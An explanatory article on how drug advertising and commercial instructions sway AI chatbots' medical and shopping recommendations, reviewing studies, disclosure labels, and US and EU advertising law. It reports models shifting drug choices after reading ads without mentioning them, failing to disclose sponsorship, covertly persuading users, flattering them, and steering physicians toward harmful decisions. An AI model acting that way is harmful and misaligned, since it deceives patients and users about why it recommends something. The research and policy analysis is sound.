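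Other results are harder to excuse as habit. *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (Pace, 2026) reports that the models tended to pass over the products doctors prescribe most and sometimes recommended products no longer on sale. Recommending a discontinued product is bad advice, even if the active ingredient is right.

The team also simulated replacing the products that patients actually received with the models' choices, which would have added $55.6 million a year to what pharmacies paid for the drugs. Wanjek describes this as "roughly eleven times the original total". The original cost was about $5.1 million if that refers to the increase alone, or about $5.6 million if it refers to the new total.

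Real costs would probably rise much less. The simulation assumes that every patient gets the product the model named, but American pharmacists can usually substitute a generic for a prescribed brand unless the doctor forbids it. The simulated increase would be more realistic for patients who insist on the name they read in the answer, or where pharmacists can't substitute.

When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat towards these but still centred on a few products. A user who asks for "the cheapest version" should therefore still check the price with a pharmacist.

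These findings make the Mount Sinai baseline look less neutral. When no advertisement was shown, 35% of answers still chose the drug being tested, which may already reflect years of promotion on the web. An advertisement for a cheaper, less familiar drug could improve a model's advice, though few companies would pay for one.

Advertising and the preference for brands probably affect different parts of the decision. If a model already picks one product 97.5% of the time, multiplying its odds by 1.7 would raise that only to 98.5%, so the manufacturer would gain little by advertising against generic copies of its own drug. It would gain much more by advertising against different drugs for the same condition, where the models' choices vary more. The two effects could then add up, with an advertisement moving the model to dapagliflozin and the model's preference for brands leading it to recommend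 dapagliflozin as Farxiga, the brand-name version.

### Brands and second choices in mental health advice

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) studied the mental health recommendations AI models make without advertising. They gave 41 models from eight developers 19 short cases, from insomnia to schizophrenia. Each case came in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each version ended with one of five questions. One left the kind of help open, and the others asked specifically about medicines, therapies, procedures or apps. The team sent every combination to every model three times and collected 35,055 answers.

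The models used brand names much more often with patients and caregivers than with clinicians. For three well-known drugs, these are the shares of answers naming the drug that included its brand name:

| Drug and brand | Clinician asks | Caregiver asks | Patient asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

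In a third of the mentions to patients and caregivers, Vyvanse appeared without the generic name. Flathers and colleagues write that the model becomes "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer", whatever the cause. They can't tell whether marketing is responsible or whether models use more familiar words with people who aren't doctors. Vyvanse also had no generic competitor in the United States until 2023, so most of what people wrote about it before then would have used the brand name.

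The comparison between patients and clinicians is also imperfect, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that described a disorder, while the patient's version did so in at most seven. That could explain some of the difference in the answers, though it seems an unlikely reason to use the brand name "Zoloft".

Apps are the clearest example of a few companies dominating the recommendations. When asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation apps Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases, and one of the two was the most recommended app in seven. In a case describing ordinary stress that needed no treatment, Headspace, the market leader, appeared in 84% of answers to the question about apps but only 6.5% of answers to the open question.

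*Curbside Chatbots* also exposes a weakness in sorting drugs into acceptable and unacceptable, since some drugs are acceptable only after another has failed. When clinicians asked an open question or one about medicines for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole in 85% of answers and risperidone in 83%. When the team had models rate each drug as a first choice, on a scale from −3 to +3, both antipsychotics scored slightly below zero, while sertraline scored +3.0.

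The two results are compatible because the models' answers almost always included guidance on when to use the drugs. Of 293 answers that mentioned one of the antipsychotics for this disorder, 291 described it as an addition to another treatment or as an option for patients who had only partly improved. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it was not a first choice.

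A model forced to pick one of four drugs cannot state the conditions under which its choice is appropriate. In an ordinary answer it could include them, but an advertisement might lead it to leave them out or move a second-choice drug to the top of the list. Either change could harm a patient, even though guidelines support the drug for some people with the same diagnosis. The Mount Sinai team could check for omissions by comparing how many conditions and warnings its free-text answers contain with and without an advertisement.

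Costs may also be a problem in mental health. Flathers and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which models recommended care that cost about three times as much as the care the treating doctors provided.

### What drug advertising does to people

Advertising can influence doctors too, so human advice isn't a neutral standard for judging AI. Richard Kravitz of the University of California, Davis, led the experiment that Public Citizen cites in its case against drug advertising. In the experiment, reported in 2005, actors made 298 visits to 152 doctors. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors.

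The actors who asked for a particular brand named Paxil, an antidepressant. The doctors prescribed an antidepressant at these rates:

| Condition acted | Asked for Paxil | Asked about medicine | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |

The actors who played patients with major depression clearly got better care when they asked about medicine. The team counted a prescription, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up appointment within two weeks as minimally acceptable care. This was given to 56% of those who made no request, 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who asked about medicine in general. An advertisement that prompts a depressed person to ask about medicine can therefore help, even if the person leaves with a different drug.

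The problem is worse for adjustment disorder, which often doesn't require an antidepressant. Asking for Paxil raised doctors' prescription rate from 10% to 55% of visits.

These increases of 22 and 45 percentage points are larger than the shift in the Mount Sinai study, but they don't show that doctors are easier to sway than AI models. The doctors were responding to a patient's request, while the models had only read an advertisement. Kravitz's team also recorded whether the doctor prescribed any antidepressant, whereas the Mount Sinai team recorded which drug the model chose. A fair comparison would give doctors the same 33 cases and show half of the doctors the advertisement first.

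Patients have to be persuaded to ask before any of this can happen, and the evidence that advertising persuades them is weaker. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022), in *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, randomly assigned 2,874 Americans at risk of heart disease to three groups, each of which watched five minutes of television advertisements. One group saw advertisements for four heart drugs, including the heart failure drug Entresto. Another saw the same advertisements with prices added, and the third saw advertisements for products such as electronics.

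People who saw drug advertisements were less likely to rule out changing their medication. The share who said they were "very unlikely" to switch was 5 percentage points lower, but the share who were "very likely" to switch was only 0.4 points higher. People who saw the advertisements were also more inclined to search for the drug online, which can now mean asking a chatbot. The advertisements had no statistically significant effect on whether people planned to ask a doctor about the drug.

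Even the positive results are uncertain. Eisenberg and colleagues tested many outcomes, and the evidence was much weaker after they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. The study also measured what people said they would do, not what their doctors later prescribed.

Adding prices did not significantly change people's intentions. A chatbot might therefore protect people from overpaying better by naming a cheaper alternative than by mentioning the advertised drug's price, though nobody in this study saw such a comparison.

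A 2022 study by the economist Bradley Shapiro used insurance claims and employment records to measure the effects of antidepressant advertising. More advertising led to slightly more new prescriptions and fewer missed days of work, and Shapiro estimated that the gain in wages was worth far more than the advertising cost. This is a serious argument against treating all drug advertising as harmful. It applies best to conditions that often go untreated, like depression.

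The Mount Sinai experiment couldn't have detected a benefit of this kind, because the models in its main test had to choose a drug for every patient. But someone who has already described their symptoms to a chatbot has less need for an advertisement to learn that treatment exists. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the models recommended an average of 11.8 treatments or other forms of help per answer to the open question.

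Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder, but on the open question the models recommended it in only 18% of answers to patients, compared with 92% of answers to clinicians. An advertisement could tell patients about the treatment when the chatbot leaves it out. A developer could do the same without advertising by training the model to mention approved treatments to patients, along with their risks and alternatives.

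## Do people notice the influence, and does a label help?

An answer that mentioned the advertisement would give its reader a reason to be careful, but the models in the Mount Sinai study usually left it out. Shryock reports that in a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% explicitly mentioned the advertisement. Jeannot gives the range across models, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6.

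### What the written answers reveal

Acknowledgement, meaning an explicit mention of the advertisement, measures whether the reader learns that promotional text was there, not how the model used it. "I have not relied on the advertisement above" and "as the sponsored message explains, this drug works well" would both count.

An answer with no mention is only slightly reassuring. Take a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model received an advertisement, and a model that never mentions one that isn't there. After an answer with no mention, the chance becomes:

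P(advertisement | no mention) = (0.5 × share of answers that omit it) / (0.5 × share of answers that omit it + 0.5)

At the study's overall rate, the reader's estimate falls from 50% to 41%. It falls to 49% at GPT-4.1's rate and to 31% at Claude Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 gave the most warnings, but they were among the least needed, because the model showed no clear shift towards the advertised drug.

According to Jeannot's figures, answers that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. For an advertisement with five claims, that would be two or three claims compared with about one.

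Repeating a claim from the advertisement doesn't prove that the claim caused the choice, since any answer that recommends a drug will list its benefits, and many of those were probably in the model's training data. The order of the answer doesn't show the cause either. A reason written after the drug's name can't have affected the choice of that name, but the same reason in the advertisement could have, because the advertisement was in the context from the start.

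A better comparison would be with answers that chose the same drug without an advertisement. If those already contained 45% of the claims, the advertisement would have added less than 8 points. Researchers could also put an obscure but true detail in the advertisement, such as the number of hospitals in a trial. If that detail appeared in the answers, it almost certainly came from the advertisement. To show that a particular claim changed the choice, they would have to remove it from the advertisement and run the cases again.

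Jeannot reports that the models' stated confidence did not change. This is the certainty expressed in a model's output, which may differ from how often it would give the same answer. There may be an innocent explanation, since a model that switches between two acceptable drugs can be equally confident that each is acceptable. But readers can't use a model's tone to tell whether advertising was present.

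Asking again with the advertisement still in place may not help a user notice its influence. In the four pairings where the model went from choosing the advertised drug 0% of the time to 100%, a suspicious user who asked again would have received the same recommendation.

### Two kinds of disclosure

Most products now label only the advertisement as "sponsored" and don't disclose that promotional text was in the model's context. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* warns that commercial influence becomes harder to locate, disclose and audit once it affects how an answer is written.

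The Mount Sinai advertisements also carried a label, but it was addressed to the model. The models' choices still shifted, and most of their written answers did not mention the advertising. The main result can't show whether the label reduced the shift, because that requires a comparison with unlabelled advertisements.

Models also often failed to disclose sponsorship in a second flight experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When a model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, it failed to make the sponsorship clear 72% of the time on average across ten open-weight models, and 69% across two OpenAI models.

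Their first attempt at this measurement put the figure at just 3%. The language model that judged the answers could also see the models' reasoning, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners" because the models had copied them from their instructions. A customer would never have seen that text, so a test of acknowledgement should count only what reaches the user.

When a company's software inserts an advertisement into the context, the same software could print a notice every time, so the company doesn't have to rely on the model to mention the ad. This wouldn't work for a manufacturer's web page or an uploaded brochure, because the software would first have to recognise the text as marketing. In those cases, the model's answer may be the only place to disclose it.

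### What shoppers noticed

The evidence on what people notice comes mostly from shopping experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

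| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

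Choosing at random would give 20% in the middle column. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias, which was most people. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were right about the books 80.1% of the time.

Putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's list had little effect, but instructing the model to sell them had a very large effect. An ordinary ChatGPT advertisement, which appears below the answer, is closer to putting the books first. The models in the Mount Sinai study fall somewhere in between, because they paraphrased an advertiser's claims without being told to sell anything.

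The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12-point reduction would leave more than half of the chatbot's effect in place. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the group without labels took part in January and the group with labels in February.

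Many participants seem not to have absorbed the warning. They could keep their book or take $1, and they chose again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the group that had seen labels, almost the same as in the groups that hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored but didn't apply this to what the chatbot told them about it.

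Participants were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These techniques predicted participants' choices better than the models' lavish praise of the sponsored books did. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when the models used each technique. The result is still a concern for medicine, because a careful answer should include caveats about a drug's side effects, and a patient can't easily tell whether the model has applied them evenly.

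All five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, persuaded people about equally well. So the resistance that the newest Claude models showed in the drug study probably wouldn't carry over to a chatbot whose operator instructs it to sell.

Books are a low-stakes purchase, and people may be more careful with medicines. They may also defer more to a chatbot on a subject they know less about.

Noticing the influence doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. This was a simpler task than choosing from thousands of books, and 61% noticed the steering. Overall, about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them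 the other way. The effect was smaller among those who noticed, but still statistically significant.

### What a label has to tell people

Some labels give people more new information than others. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group first saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a disclosure that its purpose was to persuade, and a third saw neither. In the third group, 98% knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the AI label provided almost no new information. The disclosure of intent did provide some, and the paper concludes that it reduced persuasion.

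In the same experiment, 29.5% of those who had seen no label reported having seen one, which is a reason for caution about surveys of what people notice. Some participants in the shopping experiments may likewise have reported noticing steering only because they were asked about it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A plain AI label made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about sycophancy lowered their trust in it by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw a warning at about the 43rd percentile of trust among people who saw none. As the title states, the labels did not change the chatbot's influence.

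The two results may differ because the tasks did, or because people can resist a chatbot more easily when they know its goal than when they know only that it tends to agree with them. A label for drug advertising could be more specific than either of these cues, because it can name the product.

Even then, the reader has to decide how much to discount the recommendation and can easily discount it too much. If the advertisements in the Mount Sinai study never stopped a model from recommending a drug it would otherwise have chosen, they were responsible for about a quarter of the recommendations for advertised drugs (12.6 of every 47.6), so a patient who rejected every such recommendation would be rejecting a drug the model would have recommended anyway about three times out of four. A label can give patients a reason to be suspicious, but they would need to see the model's answer without the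 advertisement to know whether the suspicion was justified.

### Doctors as a safeguard

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested whether doctors catch biased recommendations. They had 225 physicians from 42 countries make decisions about intensive-care patients with brain injuries or other neurological illness. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions from the researchers, one to help and the other to steer the physician towards harmful options.

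The steering raised harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and cut correct ones from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. Physicians with more experience were not clearly less likely to be steered.

These numbers are a poor guide to the size of an advertising effect, because a model instructed to cause harm is far more dangerous than one exposed to an advertisement. But the physicians could in principle have used their training to recognize that the options they were steered towards were wrong. They wouldn't have that advantage when an advertisement moves a recommendation between two acceptable drugs, because neither choice is a medical error.

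### From a chatbot's advice to a prescription

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced another kind of bias from a chatbot's advice to the doctor's decision. They ran a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June and early July 2025, the hospital offered a medical chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 of its doctors. The analysis covered 11,666 visits.

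The chatbot carried no advertising, but its advice was consistently more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It attached cautions to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines. It recommended diagnostic tests without caution in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

The doctors' decisions moved the same way. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from an average of 23%. Only 17.1% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who used it was much larger:

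effect of using the chatbot = effect of offering it / share who used it = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The effects occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. Of the chatbot users who answered a survey, 80.6% said they had told their doctor about it. Few patients responded, so the true share may be lower. The result still suggests that the earlier hypothetical figure of one in ten patients raising the chatbot's suggestion with a doctor could be too low for people who already have an appointment.

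Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. Caution about medicines is also reasonable when no doctor has examined the person yet. But when the researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, between 10% and 56% of each model's medicine mentions were recommendations without a caution. A difference that large must come partly from how companies build their models.

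The experiment is good evidence that a consistent bias in a chatbot's advice can change what doctors prescribe. It is less certain that advertising would do the same, because the Sichuan chatbot affected whether patients received any medicine, whereas an advertiser wants to change which medicine they receive. A chatbot that warns patients about medicines in general might also weaken an advertisement for a particular drug. That effect couldn't appear in the Mount Sinai study when the models had to choose one of four drugs.

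### Checks a reader can make

Someone reading a single answer cannot reliably tell whether an advertisement affected it. The answer may be medically sound, confidently worded and free of any mention of advertising whether or not there was an advertisement.

The best-tested remedy is to tell the model how to choose, as in the flight experiment, where the prompt asked for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable option. In the *Nature Health* study described by Wanjek, asking for cheaper or generic medicines helped somewhat, so it makes sense for patients who care about price to say so in the question. Neither experiment included a drug advertisement, so it is not known how well these requests would counteract one.

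Other common advice is sensible but untested against advertising:

- **Start a new conversation.** Хусаинов recommends asking in a "clean" window. This should remove any promotional text left over from earlier messages, but it can't stop the chatbot from finding the same manufacturer's page again.
- **Ask about every option in equal detail.** The book experiment gives a reason to do this, since the models there were most persuasive when they neglected the alternatives.
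- **Try a second chatbot.** If it recommends a different drug, the choice is probably open enough to discuss with a doctor. Agreement means less, because models from different companies can share a preference for the same familiar products.
- **Check the sources.** Jeannot advises doctors to demand sources and read them. This catches false claims, but an advertisement can mislead with true ones by leaving out what is good about the competing drugs.

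Doctors could also choose a treatment before they look at the chatbot's answer, so that they have their own choice to compare it with. Physicians in the steering experiment had no such comparison if they consulted the model first. Patients can tell the doctor when a suggestion came from a chatbot, and whether they remember seeing an advertisement for the drug. The doctor can then consider whether they would have prescribed the drug if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

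## Do the rules on drug advertising cover AI answers?

American law requires a company that advertises a prescription drug to describe the risks along with the benefits. Congress wrote most of that requirement in 1962, with printed advertisements in mind. The requirement almost certainly covers a drug company's advertisement in a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to the answer the chatbot writes.

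### What a drug advertisement must contain

Under section 502(n) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Misbranded drugs and devices* in the U.S. Code), a prescription drug is misbranded, and so illegal to sell, if its advertisements lack certain information. The manufacturer must list the ingredients, give the generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name, and summarise the drug's effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (reasons for some patients not to take it).

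The FDA's detailed rules on prescription drug advertising are in 21 CFR 202.1. An advertisement breaks them if it is false or misleading, omits important facts or lacks "fair balance" between benefits and risks. The regulation sets no fixed ratio between the two. If a company describes a drug's benefits in detail, it must also summarize the risks truthfully, and a summary of comparable depth and detail is sufficient. The risks must also be about as prominent and readable as the benefits. A correct warning in one part of an advertisement does not make up for a misleading claim in another.

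Fair balance requires an advertisement to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. The advertisement doesn't have to mention competing drugs, but a company needs substantial evidence to suggest that its drug is safer or more effective than a competitor. An advertisement can therefore obey every rule and still lead a model to recommend one acceptable option over another, as in the Mount Sinai study.

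Some advertisements don't need to mention risks. A "reminder" advertisement gives a drug's name without saying what it treats. Companies can't use this format for drugs that carry the FDA's most serious type of warning. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes "help-seeking" advertisements, which list symptoms and suggest seeing a doctor but name no drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, usually oversees help-seeking advertisements.

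The regulation lists journals, magazines, newspapers, radio, television and telephone systems, but not chatbots. An archived FDA page, *Advertising/Labeling Definitions*, explains that the list is not complete and that the agency also regulates advertising "on computer programs". The rules therefore very likely cover an advertisement that a manufacturer places in a chatbot.

### A balanced advertisement and an unbalanced answer

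Suppose the manufacturer of drug A, a heart failure medicine, advertises in a chatbot that the drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. The advertisement also lists the side effects and warns people with type 1 diabetes not to take the drug, so it meets the rules. The advertisement enters the model's context, and a patient then asks which of four drugs would suit her. The chatbot recommends drug A because it keeps people out of hospital. The answer repeats the advertised benefit, as models in the Mount Sinai study often did, but mentions none of the risks.

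The manufacturer didn't write that answer. If it had published the answer as an advertisement, it would have broken the law, because the answer makes a claim about effectiveness with no balancing information. Picking drug A over three others may also imply a comparison that the manufacturer would need evidence to make.

#### The drug maker

Section 502(n) applies to advertisements "issued or caused to be issued by" a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. The manufacturer is clearly responsible for its own advertisement, which was lawful. The dispute would be over whether the manufacturer also caused the chatbot's answer to be issued.

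The manufacturer may have caused the answer in the everyday sense, since an experiment could show that the model would have recommended something else without the advertisement. In law, the phrase more naturally describes a manufacturer that hires an agency to write an advertisement or pays a magazine to print one. On that reading, the manufacturer is not responsible for an answer it did not write, order or see. This is an interpretation of the statute and is not settled law.

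In draft guidance on social media from January 2014, the FDA similarly proposed to hold a company responsible for promotion on someone else's website if the company had any control or influence over the content, but not if it only provided money. Draft guidance isn't binding, and Public Citizen complains that the FDA hasn't updated its 2014 drafts on internet advertising. If the agency took the same approach to chatbots, a manufacturer that bought an ordinary advertisement would probably not be responsible for the answer above it. It would be much more likely to be held responsible if it had written instructions for the model, paid for each recommendation or tested different wordings to find the one that models repeated without the warnings.

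A sponsored agent, a chatbot that represents an advertiser, would be the easiest case for the FDA. Under the regulation, "labeling" includes brochures, letters and reference books that contain drug information from the manufacturer and are distributed on its behalf. An agent that uses a drug company's material to answer questions for that company looks much like an interactive brochure. According to FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024), promotional labeling must come with the drug's full prescribing information, so the agent would have to supply it.

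#### The chatbot company

Section 502(n) applies to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, and doesn't mention publishers. A company that only sells advertising space in its chatbot is none of these, so the FDA's advertising rules probably don't make it responsible for the chatbot's answers.

The FTC has a better claim, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so the law is more useful than most against an advertisement that influences a model's answers by accident.

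The FTC also considers an advertisement deceptive if its format hides that it is an advertisement, and its policies expect people who endorse a product to disclose payment from the seller. In a May 2023 post, FTC staff applied this idea to AI and advised companies to tell people when a commercial relationship is steering an answer towards a product. The post is advice rather than a rule, and the agency's leadership has changed since.

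In the example, the patient could not tell from a "sponsored" label on the advertisement that the advertisement had affected the answer, and that fact would matter to most people choosing a medicine. The FTC would have an even stronger case against a company that, like OpenAI, had promised to keep advertisements from influencing answers, because the promise itself would be false. The agency would still need evidence, such as internal records or a controlled test, that the advertisement had reached the model and changed its recommendations.

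Congress has partly divided the work between the FDA and the FTC. On matters that the FDA's rules cover, section 502(n) exempts prescription drug advertisements from sections 52 to 57 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which include a specific ban on false drug advertising. It does not mention section 45, which bans deception generally, so the law seems to leave the FTC free to act against a misleading answer. But the FTC has long left prescription drug advertising to the FDA and concentrated on over-the-counter medicines.

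A chatbot company might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what other people post. The defence looks weak when the company's own model produced the answer. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who drafted section 230, have said that it doesn't cover text generated by AI, though their opinion doesn't bind a court.

#### Possibly neither

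The model might instead find the same claims on the manufacturer's website while searching the web. If the website describes the risks properly and nobody has paid the chatbot company, probably neither company has broken an advertising rule, even though the patient reads the same one-sided answer as before. The closest comparison is a journalist who repeats a press release and leaves out the side effects, which is poor journalism but doesn't break the rules on drug advertising. There is also no payment for the FTC to require anyone to disclose.

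A harmed patient could still sue, but the prescription makes this harder. In many American courts, the learned intermediary doctrine lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. Public Citizen argues that this lets companies market drugs aggressively to patients with little risk of liability. A chatbot company would probably similarly argue that the doctor knew the risks and chose to prescribe. It is uncertain how far courts would accept this argument from a company that advises patients directly.

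### The European ban

The advertisement in the example would be illegal in the European Union, where a 2001 directive requires member states to prohibit advertising prescription medicines to the public. Companies may still advertise to health professionals, so an AI tool for doctors could carry drug advertisements there.

The directive defines advertising by its purpose, which is to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of medicines. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Frede Damgaard, a Danish journalist who had written on his website about the benefits of a rosehip powder. The court ruled that such information can be advertising even if the writer is entirely independent of the manufacturer and the seller, but left the Danish court to decide whether Damgaard's purpose was promotional.

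European law can therefore apply to a chatbot company more easily than section 502(n) can. But a prosecutor would have to show that the answer was designed to promote the drug. That would be difficult if an advertiser's text had influenced the answer without anyone intending it.

A 2011 ruling by the same court, in a dispute between the drug companies MSD and Merckle, is also relevant to answers drawn from manufacturers' websites. The court allowed a manufacturer to publish a medicine's approved leaflet online, complete and unaltered, for people who went looking for it. It warned that information the manufacturer had selected or rewritten could count as advertising. Chatbots select and rewrite almost everything they use, but the court did not decide whether information could count as advertising when someone other than the manufacturer had rewritten it.

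### Practice Fusion and paid alerts

American law is much clearer when a drug company deliberately buys influence over medical advice. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, provided doctors with software for keeping patients' records. The software was free for years, and advertising paid for much of it. It also displayed alerts suggesting what a doctor might do for the patient whose record was open.

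According to the US Department of Justice, Practice Fusion asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids. It also made deals with other drug companies, which helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, decide which patients would trigger them and, in some cases, write the text. Some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. Bloomberg reported that the pain alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019.

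In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, including about $26 million for the criminal case. The rest settled civil claims, some of them over false statements about what the software could do. That November, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that partly concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

The criminal charges rested on the Anti-Kickback Statute, not on advertising rules. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept money for recommending a product that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, will cover. Because Practice Fusion settled, no court had to decide how the law applies to medical software in a disputed case. Still, the settlement and Purdue's plea leave little doubt that prosecutors will treat a paid recommendation in software like one from a doctor.

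An advertisement that sways a model unintentionally is different because nobody has sold the recommendation. The manufacturer pays for space on the screen, and the change in the answer is a side effect that both companies may be unaware of. Drug companies have long bought space openly in medical journals, and prosecutors don't normally treat that as a kickback.

The difference could shrink as companies learn more. A chatbot company that runs the Mount Sinai test on its own product will find out whether advertisements change the chatbot's recommendations. It could use the result to fix the problem. But if its sales staff instead tell drug companies how many extra recommendations an advertisement brings, a prosecutor could argue that the company is selling recommendations. The Anti-Kickback Statute would still apply only where a federal programme paid for the drug, but Medicare alone covers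 most Americans over 65.

### The journal editors' standard

Medical journals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that journals should not sell advertisements to run beside articles on the same product, that advertisements should be easy to recognise, and that editors should have the final say over them. These are professional standards, so a journal that ignores them may lose authors' and readers' respect but hasn't broken the law.

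EBSCO, whose clinical tool competes with tools that carry advertising, writes that some AI tools for doctors already do what the editors' standard forbids. It objects especially to drug advertisements that appear while a doctor waits for an answer.

A journal's staff can compare an article with the advertisements before they print the page. An AI tool has to do this within seconds for every answer. It could check the finished answer against the advertisement and drop the advertisement if both concern the same drug. A stricter version would also drop it if both concern the same condition. The advertising software would have to read the answer, but the model that wrote the answer would never need to see the advertisement, so the check would not weaken the separation between the model and the advertising.

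### Regulation up to December 2026

#### The FDA's campaign

The FDA announced a crackdown on misleading drug advertising on 9 September 2025. By 30 September 2026 it had sent drug companies 296 letters about promotional material, including 212 warning letters (Rijo, 2026, *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*). Of the warning letters, 98% were about digital promotion, and 201 concerned websites for particular brands. These figures come from the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies and would prefer regulators to focus on other media. Even so, 212 is far more than the 40 warning letters sent from 2017 to 2023, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of letter.

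The letters about websites could indirectly improve chatbots' answers, because a model that searches the web may retrieve the corrected pages. But the letters can't ensure that the model repeats the warnings on those pages.

The FDA is also paying more attention to an advertisement's overall impression, according to lawyers writing in Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print*. This approach would suit a chatbot, where a patient might see an enthusiastic answer directly above a careful advertisement. But the FDA sends these letters to drug companies, which are responsible only for the advertisement.

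The FDA's largest planned change concerns broadcasting. Since 1997, television and radio advertisements have been able to state the main risks and refer people elsewhere for the rest, an arrangement called "adequate provision". The FDA wants to end this and require advertisements to include the full risk information. *Experts*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that experts think this could amount to a ban because airtime is expensive. In July the agency classed the plan as "economically significant" (Coats, 2026, *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio*), but it was still at an early stage in November.

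The change would not apply to text in a chatbot. It might lead to more drug advertising there, since companies that stop advertising on television would have money to spend elsewhere. Drug companies already spent $18.7 billion on digital advertising in 2025, compared with $6.9 billion on television, according to the Video Advertising Bureau.

#### Public Citizen's petition

Public Citizen's July petition asks for a complete ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public, which goes further than the FDA's plans. The petition relies on section 502(n), but that section presents two legal obstacles. It specifies what companies must include in advertisements to consumers, which suggests that Congress did not mean to let the FDA forbid such advertisements. It also prevents the agency from requiring advance approval of advertisements except in extraordinary circumstances.

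The other obstacle is the First Amendment. In *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, Zywicki (2026) objects even to the FDA's narrower broadcasting plan on this ground. He cites a 1976 case about pharmacists who wanted to advertise drug prices, in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects commercial speech. A lawyer from Public Citizen argued the case for consumers.

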